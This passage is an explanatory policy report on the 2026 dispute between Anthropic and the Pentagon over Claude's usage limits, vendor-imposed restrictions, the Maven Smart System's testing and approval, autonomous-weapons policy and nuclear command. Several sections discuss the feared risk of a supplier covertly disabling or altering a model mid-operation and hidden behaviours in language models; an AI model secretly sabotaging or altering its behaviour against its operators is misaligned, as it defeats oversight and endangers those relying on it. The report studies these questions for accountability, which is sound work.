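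Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company argued that AI allows practices that existing law was not written to address. Laws about individual searches or records may do little to regulate software that combines millions of records into profiles. Amodei also said that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon, and offered to help it switch suppliers if it preferred.

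The Pentagon's objection was mainly about authority. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He said that if the company didn't accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

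Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. CSIS cites reports that US forces used Claude through MSS during the war with Iran, which began on 28 February.

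Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, set out the formal reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a black box controlled by a hostile company. He also wrote that Anthropic had asked for a role in approving operational decisions, had attacked the department through the press, and had questioned the use of its technology in an active operation. Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei a draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

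### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the ban in March. The government appealed in April (Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026)), and on 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Lin found little evidence behind Michael's memo. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivery. The model doesn't change by itself, and to update it Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Michael explained that the "approval role" referred to a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic reportedly said the Pentagon would have to call for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. An Anthropic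 executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei had later confirmed that the company had no objection. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which declined in April to suspend the designation, partly because it didn't want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude's design to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

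The judges applied different laws and gave the defense secretary different amounts of deference, but they also seem to have had different risks in mind. Lin's findings are strongest for a model that the Pentagon already has. Katsas's concern makes more sense for the next version, which Anthropic would train, because no test can rule out every hidden behaviour in a large language model. But that is true of every developer's models, so the argument against Anthropic in particular depends on whether its refusal to accept the contract terms is evidence that it might sabotage its own product. Openly declining a use is very different from secretly disabling it, and the published record contains no sign that Anthropic planned to do the latter.

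On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request. The full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work.

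### What other developers agreed to

CSIS reports that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026, have agreed to supply models on classified networks. Only OpenAI has published a substantial part of its terms. The entries below for Google and SpaceX are based on press reports from the first half of 2026.

| Developer | Uses permitted | Limits | Is nuclear command named? |
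|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the ban | Many intelligence and military uses | No mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare | No |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans; no independent control of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | No |
| Google | Reportedly any lawful government purpose | Reportedly a statement that the AI is not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but no veto | Not in the reported wording |
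| SpaceX/xAI | Reportedly all lawful uses | None published | Nothing published |

OpenAI's limits resemble Anthropic's but depend more on existing rules. The contract bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That policy requires only "appropriate" human judgement and doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons (see the first section). OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so a later change in policy wouldn't loosen the limits, but the limits are still only as strict as those rules were.

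OpenAI also says that it will run its models only in the cloud, keep its own safety systems in place and have cleared employees involved. In a leaked staff memo, Amodei dismissed this arrangement as "safety theater". As a competitor, he had reason to criticize it, but outsiders cannot check how well the safeguards work. If OpenAI's description is accurate, it has more influence over its models while they are running than Anthropic had over Claude. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's warning about a vendor interfering in the middle of an operation.

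None of the published terms mention nuclear command. Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare would presumably have covered a system that launched nuclear weapons by itself. OpenAI's contract also forbids using its models to take over other high-stakes decisions that require human approval under law or policy, which would include a launch order. But a language model could summarise intelligence about an adversary's missile forces for officers at STRATCOM without breaching the published limits. A person would still make the decision, but the model's summary would have influenced what that person believed.

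The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that, during the negotiations, the Pentagon had asked Anthropic whether it could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. According to a defence official, Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call the company and work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had agreed to missile defence uses. Both sides would probably accept that nobody should have to telephone a supplier while a missile is in flight, so any limit that affects missile warning or defence has to be clear well in advance.

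### Companies that also work on nuclear systems

The main NC3 contractors are mostly large, long-established defence companies. Lockheed Martin builds infrared satellites for missile warning. Northrop Grumman is developing the E-130J, which will replace the Navy's E-6B as the aircraft that relays launch orders to submarines. Boeing has a contract for the next generation of protected nuclear communications satellites. Sierra Nevada Corporation won a $13 billion contract in 2024 to build the Air Force's next airborne command post.

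Some of these companies also work on AI for conventional forces. Northrop Grumman and Sierra Nevada are partners in TITAN, a Palantir-led project to build truck-mounted ground stations for the Army. A TITAN station uses AI to process data from satellites and other sensors and find targets for long-range weapons. Companies that work on both nuclear and conventional systems have the engineers, the clearances and a commercial reason to reuse what works. Their nuclear and conventional products don't necessarily share code, though, and different teams usually build them under separate contracts and security rules.

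Palantir is not one of the main NC3 contractors, but it has customers with nuclear duties. In 2021 it won a contract worth about $90 million to supply safety analysis software to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear warheads. DefenseScoop reported that the five commands in Palantir's first plans for the 2024 Maven contract included Northern Command and NORAD, which assesses missile warnings. This puts Maven in the same headquarters as the people who make that assessment, but it isn't evidence that Maven has a part in missile warning, because NORAD also tracks aircraft and has plenty of other work for such software.

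The model developers also have nuclear customers. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to provide a model to Los Alamos and other national laboratories for purposes that include nuclear security research. According to the District Court, when Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic, the NNSA told its teams to pause work that used Claude and sent the company stop-work orders. Warhead safety and laboratory research are far removed from launch orders, but a rule barring suppliers of conventional AI from all nuclear work would come too late, because some have already taken it on.

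### Should a supplier be able to set limits?

The usual argument against vendor limits is that voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. A more practical argument is that if five suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, an officer in the middle of an operation might not know which tools were available. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer, who is at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, accepts that companies may criticise the government and decline its business.

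The argument for limits starts from gaps in the law. An "any lawful use" term adds no restriction where no law applies, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policies without asking Congress. A contract term is harder to change because both sides have to agree. Developers may also know better than their customers where a model fails, and Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons rested partly on this point. A developer can set limits for that reason without claiming authority over military strategy, just as an aircraft manufacturer can set a maximum speed. The docket lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries, retired senior officers and Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary.

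The comparison with aircraft works less well for surveillance. Amodei did raise a technical worry, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended. But the main objection was to what the government might do with a tool that worked, and that is a political judgement for legislatures to make. If Congress hasn't made it, a company's refusal can keep the question open for a while but can't settle it. Google's withdrawal from Maven shows how little one refusal achieves when competitors are willing to do the work.

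Vendor limits are also hard to enforce. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon did with Claude, so it would have learned of a violation only from a leak or from the Pentagon itself. A supplier with more access could enforce more, but it would also gain some of the power over operations that the Pentagon fears suppliers having. It seems reasonable for a supplier to set a few narrow limits before it signs, and for the government to accept them or buy elsewhere. Requiring the supplier's permission case by case during operations is much harder to defend. Because these limits are weak, they are a poor substitute for legislation on uses as important as nuclear command.

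In July 2026 a defence bill in Congress included language to stop the Pentagon from designating a US company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). Such a law would protect companies from being punished for refusing terms, without obliging the Pentagon to buy from them. It would also preserve some of the check that vendors provide on military use of AI, since companies are less able to insist on limits if doing so could lose them other customers.

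### Dependence on one supplier

The dispute also showed how much the Pentagon relied on one model. Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified networks, and for a time MSS had no alternative. Michael said the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and promised this would not happen again. He said he couldn't simply turn on other models, because connecting one to a classified system takes a lot of work.

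The March order gave Pentagon offices 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 11 September officials still planned to finish moving classified work by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Litigation may explain some of the delay. Seven months is quick by Pentagon standards, but it is a long time to depend on a supplier that the government has called a threat to national security.

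A unit that replaces Claude with another model has to do more than move the connection. If the unit has built an assistant that summarises reports about missile launchers, the instructions its staff wrote for Claude may work less well with the new model, which will also make different mistakes. Staff will have to relearn which kinds of summary to distrust, and someone will have to repeat the tests that the unit ran on the old assistant.

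Replacing Palantir would be much harder than replacing a model. The company says its software works with many models, which makes it easier to switch developers. But MSS contains the rules for combining hundreds of data sources, the permissions that determine who sees what, and the procedures for approving a strike. Even if the Pentagon owns all the data, another company would have to rebuild most of this before taking over, and users would have to learn a new system. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that if MSS became the main platform for command and control, it would lock the Pentagon in for a decade.

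Access to code matters for a similar reason. A customer that cannot inspect or modify a program has to rely on the supplier to find and fix its faults. In a September 2025 internal memo, an Army technology official described an early version of a battlefield network built by Anduril, Palantir and others as a black box. The official warned that the Army could not control who saw what or verify that the software was secure. The Army later said it had dealt with the problems, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Access to code would help less with a language model, because even its developers can't fully explain why it gives a particular answer.

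The Pentagon could reduce its dependence by requiring published interfaces, the right to export its data in a form that competitors can use, and regular trials in which a unit does its work on a different supplier's system. Each of these costs money, and a second platform might bring back the disconnected databases that MSS replaced. That risk matters because poor connections between systems may have contributed to the strike on the school in Minab. But when every command and several allies use one platform, a fault in it can reach all of them at once.

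## Testing, approval and oversight

Several Pentagon offices have a chance to catch faults in the Maven Smart System (MSS) before they reach users, and each looks for a different kind. Suppose units in the Middle East want a better version of the detector that finds truck-mounted missile launchers, because the current one works poorly in dust.

### From a request to a working tool

A software programme can start with less paperwork than a ship or missile programme. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) said in 2023 that its part of Maven would use the Software Acquisition Pathway, according to Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record*. Under those rules, the organisation that wants the software writes a short statement of its needs and provides people to try early versions. The programme office must deliver something usable at least once a year, and users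 can revise their needs during development. This suits software that detects launchers, because an enemy may change its camouflage in ways nobody can predict. But unless someone sets a written standard, such as finding 90% of launchers in dusty images, the software may never face a test it could fail.

The developer and the programme office first test the detector on labelled images they kept out of its training. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) explains that the test set has to be representative and large enough to give statistically meaningful results. That is hard for rare targets. If the set contains 20 launchers in dust and the detector finds 18, the 95% confidence range for its true success rate is about 70% to 97%. With 180 out of 200, the range narrows to between 85% and 93%, but 200 images of an adversary's newest launcher in dust may not exist.

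In operational testing, ordinary users then try the tool in realistic conditions. A detector that did well on the test images can still fail here if it produces too many false flags for people to review. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone outside the buying organisations would judge whether major systems work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from about 94 staff to 46, arguing that it duplicated other work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Much testing will continue because the services have their own test agencies, but a service often wants to buy the system it is testing, and the central office now has fewer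 people to question the results.

Before the software can run on a classified network, an authorising official must accept the security risk in writing. The official's staff check who can access it, whether data can leak between classification levels, and whether an intruder could alter the software. Others are responsible for checking how many launchers the detector finds, so a tool can have a valid authorisation and still perform poorly.

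The authorising official can also approve a process for updates in advance, so that the programme office doesn't need a new decision each time. Retraining can make a detector better in dust but worse in snow, so testers need to repeat the old tests as well as run new ones. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 leaves little time for this with commercial models, which it aims to deploy within 30 days of their public release. The strategy also set up a board that can waive internal rules not required by law, including rules on testing. The strategy's rationale is that moving too slowly is more dangerous than using an imperfect model. That is a reasonable risk to take with software that summarises supply reports, because users can correct many of its mistakes later, but a much worse one with software that proposes targets.

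Testers also have to check code that AI helped to write. Pentagon guidance on AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

If the new detector contributes to a bad strike, the command responsible usually investigates first. The Pentagon's inspector general, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and congressional committees can also investigate. The Pentagon told GAO that its policies didn't require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases, so the findings may not reach the next buyer. Officials also miss chances to reuse good contract terms on testing and data rights. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to start collecting these lessons.

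### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves once activated. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

Unless an exemption applies, such a weapon needs approval from senior officials before development and again before deployment (Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*). The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They consider whether:

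- operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force;
- the weapon will stay within the time and area its operators intended, or else stop or ask for instructions;
- realistic tests show that it works against an enemy who adapts.

Lawyers review the weapon separately. If the developer later changes the software, testers must confirm that the safety features still work. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in an urgent case, but not the legal review.

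The phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in Pentagon policy when CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* examined the version before the 2023 rewrite. According to Breaking Defense, the rewrite added a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the process, but no major new limits.

Several kinds of system are exempt from the senior review. One is a gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles while a sailor supervises. Another is the semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that an operator has selected. This exemption is broad because the weapon may still find, track, identify and prioritise possible targets, and time the shot. The directive doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons.

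MSS, as the Pentagon describes it, would probably avoid the senior review. Officials could say that it isn't a weapon. Even if they counted it as part of one, an officer would still choose the launcher from the list, so the combination would be semi-autonomous. The law of war and ordinary testing would still apply, but no senior panel would have to ask how well the officer can judge the list.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials have read the definition of an autonomous weapon too narrowly. The definition concerns what a system does, but people apply it mainly to drones and missiles. CSIS would count software itself as an autonomous weapon if it combines sensor data, picks a target and sends a drone to attack it without human intervention. That seems right, but this reading would not cover MSS as long as a person approves each strike, even if that person has 72 seconds to decide.

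There is a good practical reason to keep recommendation software out of this review, since three of the Pentagon's busiest officials cannot examine every program that produces a ranking. A lighter review for software whose output can lead to a strike would be more workable, and could test how often users notice bad recommendations. This review would need to be repeated if the software's use changed. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that it would be "a big deal" if MSS moved from proposing targets for people to review to carrying out the targeting itself.

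### The 2026 rules and the people to apply them

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* expresses hope that the update will tighten the definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

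NSPM-11 also covers software that only makes recommendations. National security agencies must ensure that all AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and results, and to correct the system. For the launcher detector, this would mean testing it in weather it wasn't built for and tracking its errors after deployment. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval if US forces depend on that system.

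These duties are sensible, but the memorandum does not specify testing methods. The defense secretary and the director of national intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard methods for review, with publication "where appropriate". Trump also withdrew the previous administration's memorandum on AI and national security and its associated guidance, and ordered a classified annex, so the public cannot see everything that replaced the earlier rules.

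The Pentagon has also had trouble finding people to do this work. Its Responsible AI Division had filled three of its 10 authorised positions in February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), which covers a GAO audit published on 14 October. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. The council that coordinates the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because staff were busy with other tasks, including guidance on generative AI.

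These figures make it less likely that different parts of the Pentagon apply the same standard, but they don't show that MSS went untested, because the division doesn't test every tool itself. GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staffing needs and give the council a formal charter.

### The Feinberg memo

Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg's memo of 9 March 2026 reassigned several of the steps described above. It also made MSS a program of record, as NGA had done with its part of Maven in November 2023. The four-page memo set almost two dozen tasks for officials to finish by the end of September, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*.

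Under the memo, MSS would move from NGA to the Chief Digital and AI Office, and the under secretary for research and engineering would take over as authorising official for MSS and its commercial cloud. The contracts would go through an existing Army agreement. Particle.news' *Pentagon Makes Palantir’s Maven an Official Program of Record*, summarising Reuters, reported that oversight would move within 30 days. MSS would also enter the Pentagon's five-year spending plan once the whole change took effect.

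Feinberg wrote that the new status would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and make clear who was accountable. None of the tasks reporters described includes a maximum error rate for MSS or a specific test it has to pass. A separate budget line gives Congress something specific to ask about, but money and better administration won't show whether the detector works in dust.

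The Pentagon has not publicly confirmed that the transfer is complete, so it is unclear whether it met the September deadline. The deadline was flexible because the research and engineering office could change the timetable if a task would delay delivery of MSS to the forces. Probasco called the schedule aggressive for a program that had grown so quickly. A former senior defence official suspected that the rush had left security flaws but did not identify any.

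The transfer also put more of the checking under the same leadership. The Chief Digital and AI Office had joined the research and engineering organisation in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. One under secretary, Emil Michael, therefore oversees the office that runs MSS and is responsible for accepting its security risk. This lets Congress hold one official accountable if something goes wrong. However, an official who has promised to deliver the software quickly may be less willing to delay it, which makes the cuts at the independent testing office more worrying.

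### Audits of CJADC2

Auditors had already criticised CJADC2, the wider effort that Feinberg wanted MSS to support. In April 2025, six years after CJADC2 began, the services were still pursuing projects largely in isolation, according to GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025). GAO warned that this approach would probably deliver capability much more slowly, if at all. According to a summary of the report by Executive Gov, a trade news site, the Pentagon wasn't sharing lessons from its experiments with everyone who needed them, and excessive classification made data harder to share. CJADC2's leaders told the auditors that such problems were "beyond their purview".

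GAO made three recommendations, including a framework to guide investment and measure progress, and a way to share lessons. Feinberg's memo eleven months later addressed some of the same problems. In it, he asked Michael to produce a plan for speeding up CJADC2 and to consider whether a single manager should run it, possibly with MSS as part of that manager's office. A manager could settle disputes between the services, but would still need the progress measures GAO recommended. Without them, the Pentagon could report more connections and users every year and still not know whether commanders were making better decisions.

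The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (2025), published in July, assessed work on sharing information with allies. On 10 February 2026, a month before Feinberg took MSS away from NGA, the inspector general issued a separate evaluation of how effectively NGA had integrated Maven. That evaluation is classified, so it's unclear whether its findings influenced Feinberg's decision. In June 2026 the office announced a follow-up on unresolved AI recommendations, including those from the Maven evaluation (DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026)).

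### What Congress has asked for

Congress requires the Pentagon to report changes to Directive 3000.09. The fiscal 2026 defence act, which became law in December 2025, extended this requirement to waivers. It also required the Pentagon to form a team to develop a common way of assessing AI models, and a steering committee to consider more advanced AI. These provisions should make testing more consistent, but they don't require an outside body to approve a decision-support system before use.

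The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 act, finished on 10 June, goes further. According to Liang, it would write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing. Systems would have to let operators supervise and stop them, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. A central repository would hold records of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also ban letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon, a subject that Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 act already addressed.

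The records and the repository may be the most useful parts for decision support. If one unit finds that the detector mistakes school buses for launchers, other units could learn of it before making the same mistake. Investigators of a strike could also see what the software showed the reviewers. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought final passage of the Senate text was uncertain.

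### How nuclear certification differs

Four Pentagon standards for nuclear weapons require measures to prevent nuclear explosions in accidents, unauthorized deliberate arming or launch, inadvertent arming or launch, and loss of security. Before a weapon receives its arming signals, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must be less than one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and less than one in a million in an accident such as a fire.

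The F-35A fighter received its design certification to carry the B61-12 nuclear bomb in October 2023, after more than ten years of work. Engineers had to show that the aircraft and the bomb worked together and that the design met the safety criteria. For software that could affect arming or release, the Air Force also requires specialists independent of the developer to search the code for mistakes or malicious changes. Besides a certified aircraft design, a unit needs approved procedures, secure storage, a successful inspection and trained people whose reliability it monitors before it can carry the bomb. A safety group studies the complete weapon system and recommends rules for its use. Later changes to certified equipment need review.

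NC3 is harder to describe because it consists of many systems and most of its performance standards are classified. The president and the Joint Chiefs set requirements, and STRATCOM oversees the whole enterprise. Engineers test equipment against threats such as electromagnetic pulse. Sensors also need certification before their data can enter the formal missile-warning system. The first high-orbit satellite in the current infrared warning series launched in May 2011 and received certification two years later.

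| Step | MSS | Nuclear weapon system | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Users state needs and revise them | Military and nuclear agencies agree them jointly | President and Joint Chiefs set functions the system must perform |
| Testing | Test images, exercises, some independent testing | Design analysis, physical tests, independent check of critical software | Tests of accuracy, survivability and secure communication |
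| Approval | Security authorisation | Design certification, then unit certification | Security authorisation, plus certification for functions such as missile warning |
| Updates | Frequent | Slow, with review of changes to certified items | Usually slow where they affect a nuclear function |
| After a failure | Inquiry by the command, with no central AI repository | Mandatory reports, even of minor safety defects | Technical and operational review, mostly classified |

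A large neural network would have great difficulty meeting the nuclear standard. If a system completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 trials. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion in the same way would take about three billion trials. Nuclear engineers instead rely on physical barriers and separate safety devices, such as a switch that stays open until it receives a particular signal. They can analyse how these parts behave in a way that is not yet possible for a large language model.

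Applying the whole nuclear process to MSS would be a mistake, because an update that took ten years would leave soldiers with a detector trained on launchers the enemy had stopped using. The independent code check, change control and mandatory reports would be easier to copy.

### When a conventional tool reaches a nuclear user

Which certification applies to a tool's output seems to depend on how the output is delivered. Connecting MSS directly to the missile-warning system would change a certified system and require approval. If an officer at STRATCOM read an MSS summary and briefed a commander, the nuclear equipment would not change. The ordinary rules for MSS and for intelligence reports would apply, and neither set requires anyone to check whether the summary is good enough for a decision about nuclear weapons.

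Planning falls between these cases. The earlier calculation of damage expectancy assumed a 0.9 chance of getting through the enemy's defences and gave a result of about 0.58. If a detector had missed several air-defence sites and the true chance was 0.6, the result would be about 0.39. The planning software could pass every test and still produce the wrong number, because its certification would cover the arithmetic but not each estimate that someone enters.

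A spokesperson for NORAD and Northern Command told DefenseScoop that Maven's new status would help expand "AI-enabled command-and-control" at both, and that they saw it as an opportunity to "accelerate and broaden" their use of Maven for homeland defence. The spokesperson did not say in the statement whether Maven has a part in NORAD's assessment of missile warnings. STRATCOM referred DefenseScoop's questions to the Pentagon. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command already uses Maven.

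One solution would be to certify each use of a tool as well as the tool itself. Before officers at STRATCOM or NORAD relied on MSS for work that could inform a nuclear decision, someone independent of the program would test it for that purpose, and any report that drew on it would carry a label. The standard could be much lower than for a bomb, since a person can check a report against other sources. It would still be stricter than the present arrangement, in which people can start using a tool approved for one job in another just because a colleague finds it useful.

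### Secrecy and accountability

The Pentagon has good reasons to keep some test results secret. If it announced that a detector misses most launchers under a certain kind of netting, adversaries would use that netting. A list of data sources could reveal which radios US forces can intercept, and software details could help an intruder. Information about nuclear command needs even more protection, because an enemy who knew which link would fail first might be tempted to attack it.

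However, the Pentagon withholds much more than this. It cited operational security when DefenseScoop asked whether the transfer of MSS might disrupt operations, and Palantir referred questions to the Pentagon. A former senior official contrasted this silence with the videos of strikes on Iran that Hegseth was posting online. Secrecy also causes problems inside the government. GAO's finding about CJADC2 is one example. In a memo on a new pilot program, the Pentagon itself blamed outdated classification procedures for "dysfunction", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026).

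Closed oversight can provide some of the necessary scrutiny. GAO saw a classified list of more than 200 Pentagon AI activities when it chose four for its study of purchasing, and members of Congress can read the inspector general's report on Maven. But few members have staff with the clearances, time and technical knowledge to question the report. Outside researchers might notice that a test set was too small, but they can't read it.

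The Pentagon could disclose whether an independent office has tested MSS, how many recommendations from the Maven evaluation remain open, whether the September transfer is complete, and whether nuclear headquarters need separate approval to use the system. Congress and the public would learn from this whether anyone is checking the software, and an adversary would gain almost nothing.

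## Sensors, communications and forces that serve both conventional and nuclear missions

STRATCOM and NORAD would depend on equipment that also serves conventional forces even if nobody at either headquarters used the Maven Smart System (MSS). The satellites that would give the president the first sign of a nuclear attack also warn troops overseas about conventional missiles. Writers on nuclear strategy use the term "entanglement" for the sharing or mixing of conventional and nuclear forces, sensors, communications or sites, so that action against one can affect the other. Most of this entanglement is older than modern AI, but the Pentagon is now adding shared software to the shared equipment.

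### What the two missions share

The table lists the main overlaps in the United States. An adversary can usually see the equipment but has to guess which mission it is serving.

| Shared part | Conventional use | Nuclear use | What an adversary could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-warning satellites | Detecting regional missile launches and alerting defences | First warning of a nuclear attack | The orbit, but not who is using the data |
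| Missile-warning radars | Tracking satellites and supporting missile defence | Confirming a warning from space | A large fixed site and its radio signals |
| Protected communications satellites | Secure messages to conventional forces | Contact with bombers, submarines and command posts | Orbits and some signals, but not the content |
| Commercial satellites | Images and communications | Possible extra routes for messages | Launches, orbits and what the companies publish |
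| Bombers | Long-range conventional strikes | Delivery of nuclear bombs and cruise missiles | Take-offs, dispersal and flight paths, but often not the type of warhead |
| Command centres and staff | Homeland defence and strike planning | Attack assessment, nuclear planning and relaying orders | Locations, exercises and changes in radio traffic |

Satellites built to warn of nuclear attack could also detect conventional missiles without much change to their design. The Defense Support Program satellites, which operated from the 1970s, focused infrared light from a rocket onto an array of detectors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. They were meant to give leaders time to respond to a Soviet attack before it destroyed US nuclear forces. Because rockets give off heat whatever warhead they carry, the satellites also detected Iraq's conventional Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

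The radars are acquiring a larger conventional role as missiles gain range. James Acton, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear policy programme, wrote in *For Better or for Worse* (2019) that until recently only one US missile-warning radar, at Fylingdales in Britain, was likely to matter much in defending against conventional missiles. He predicted that longer-range conventional missiles would give other radars the same role.

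China has since begun to field such a missile. It can reach Alaska, according to Guillot (2026), *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot, United States Air Force*, the Senate testimony of the commander of NORAD and Northern Command, the headquarters for defending US territory. If China launched one, the satellites would detect a rocket heading for Alaska, but nobody at NORAD could tell from the heat whether the warhead was nuclear. The missile carries a glide vehicle that manoeuvres on its way to the target. Acton writes that missile-warning radars would hardly detect long-range gliders, so they might not provide the confirmation of the satellite warning that dual phenomenology relies on.

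The Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites carry jam-resistant messages for both conventional commanders and nuclear forces, and the Space Force plans to spend billions of dollars on a successor for nuclear command. The Air Force has also budgeted about $68 million for research on using commercially based technology in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Pentagon is building a large network of small satellites in low orbit as the backbone of its conventional command system. Some of them will track missiles, which could make them useful to nuclear command.

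An enemy would have to disable many small satellites to stop the messages, whereas it could do a lot of damage by disabling a few large ones. The exception is a nuclear explosion in space. Peter Hays and Sarah Mineiro warned in a 2024 Atlantic Council study of NC3 that the radiation could disable most low-orbit satellites within weeks to months unless they were hardened against it. The agency building the low-orbit network had no public plan to harden its satellites.

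Bombers and their crews serve both conventional and nuclear missions. In June 2025, B-2s, which can carry nuclear bombs, dropped conventional ones on Iran's nuclear sites. Global Strike Command runs the Air Force's bombers and land-based nuclear missiles. Its commander, General Stephen Davis, described it to senators in *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* (Davis, 2026) as a provider of long-range strike to the joint force. An adversary who saw the command's bombers disperse to other airfields could interpret this as protection against attack or as preparation for a conventional or nuclear raid.

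Staff also have mixed duties. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* lists nuclear operations, NC3, global strike and operations in the electromagnetic spectrum among STRATCOM's responsibilities. Correll, who now commands STRATCOM, said in August that commanders should expect any conflict to spread far beyond where the fighting is (Breaking Defense, *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says*, 2026). Officers who believe this will follow conventional wars closely and want the same intelligence as the commanders fighting them.

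### The plan to join the two command systems

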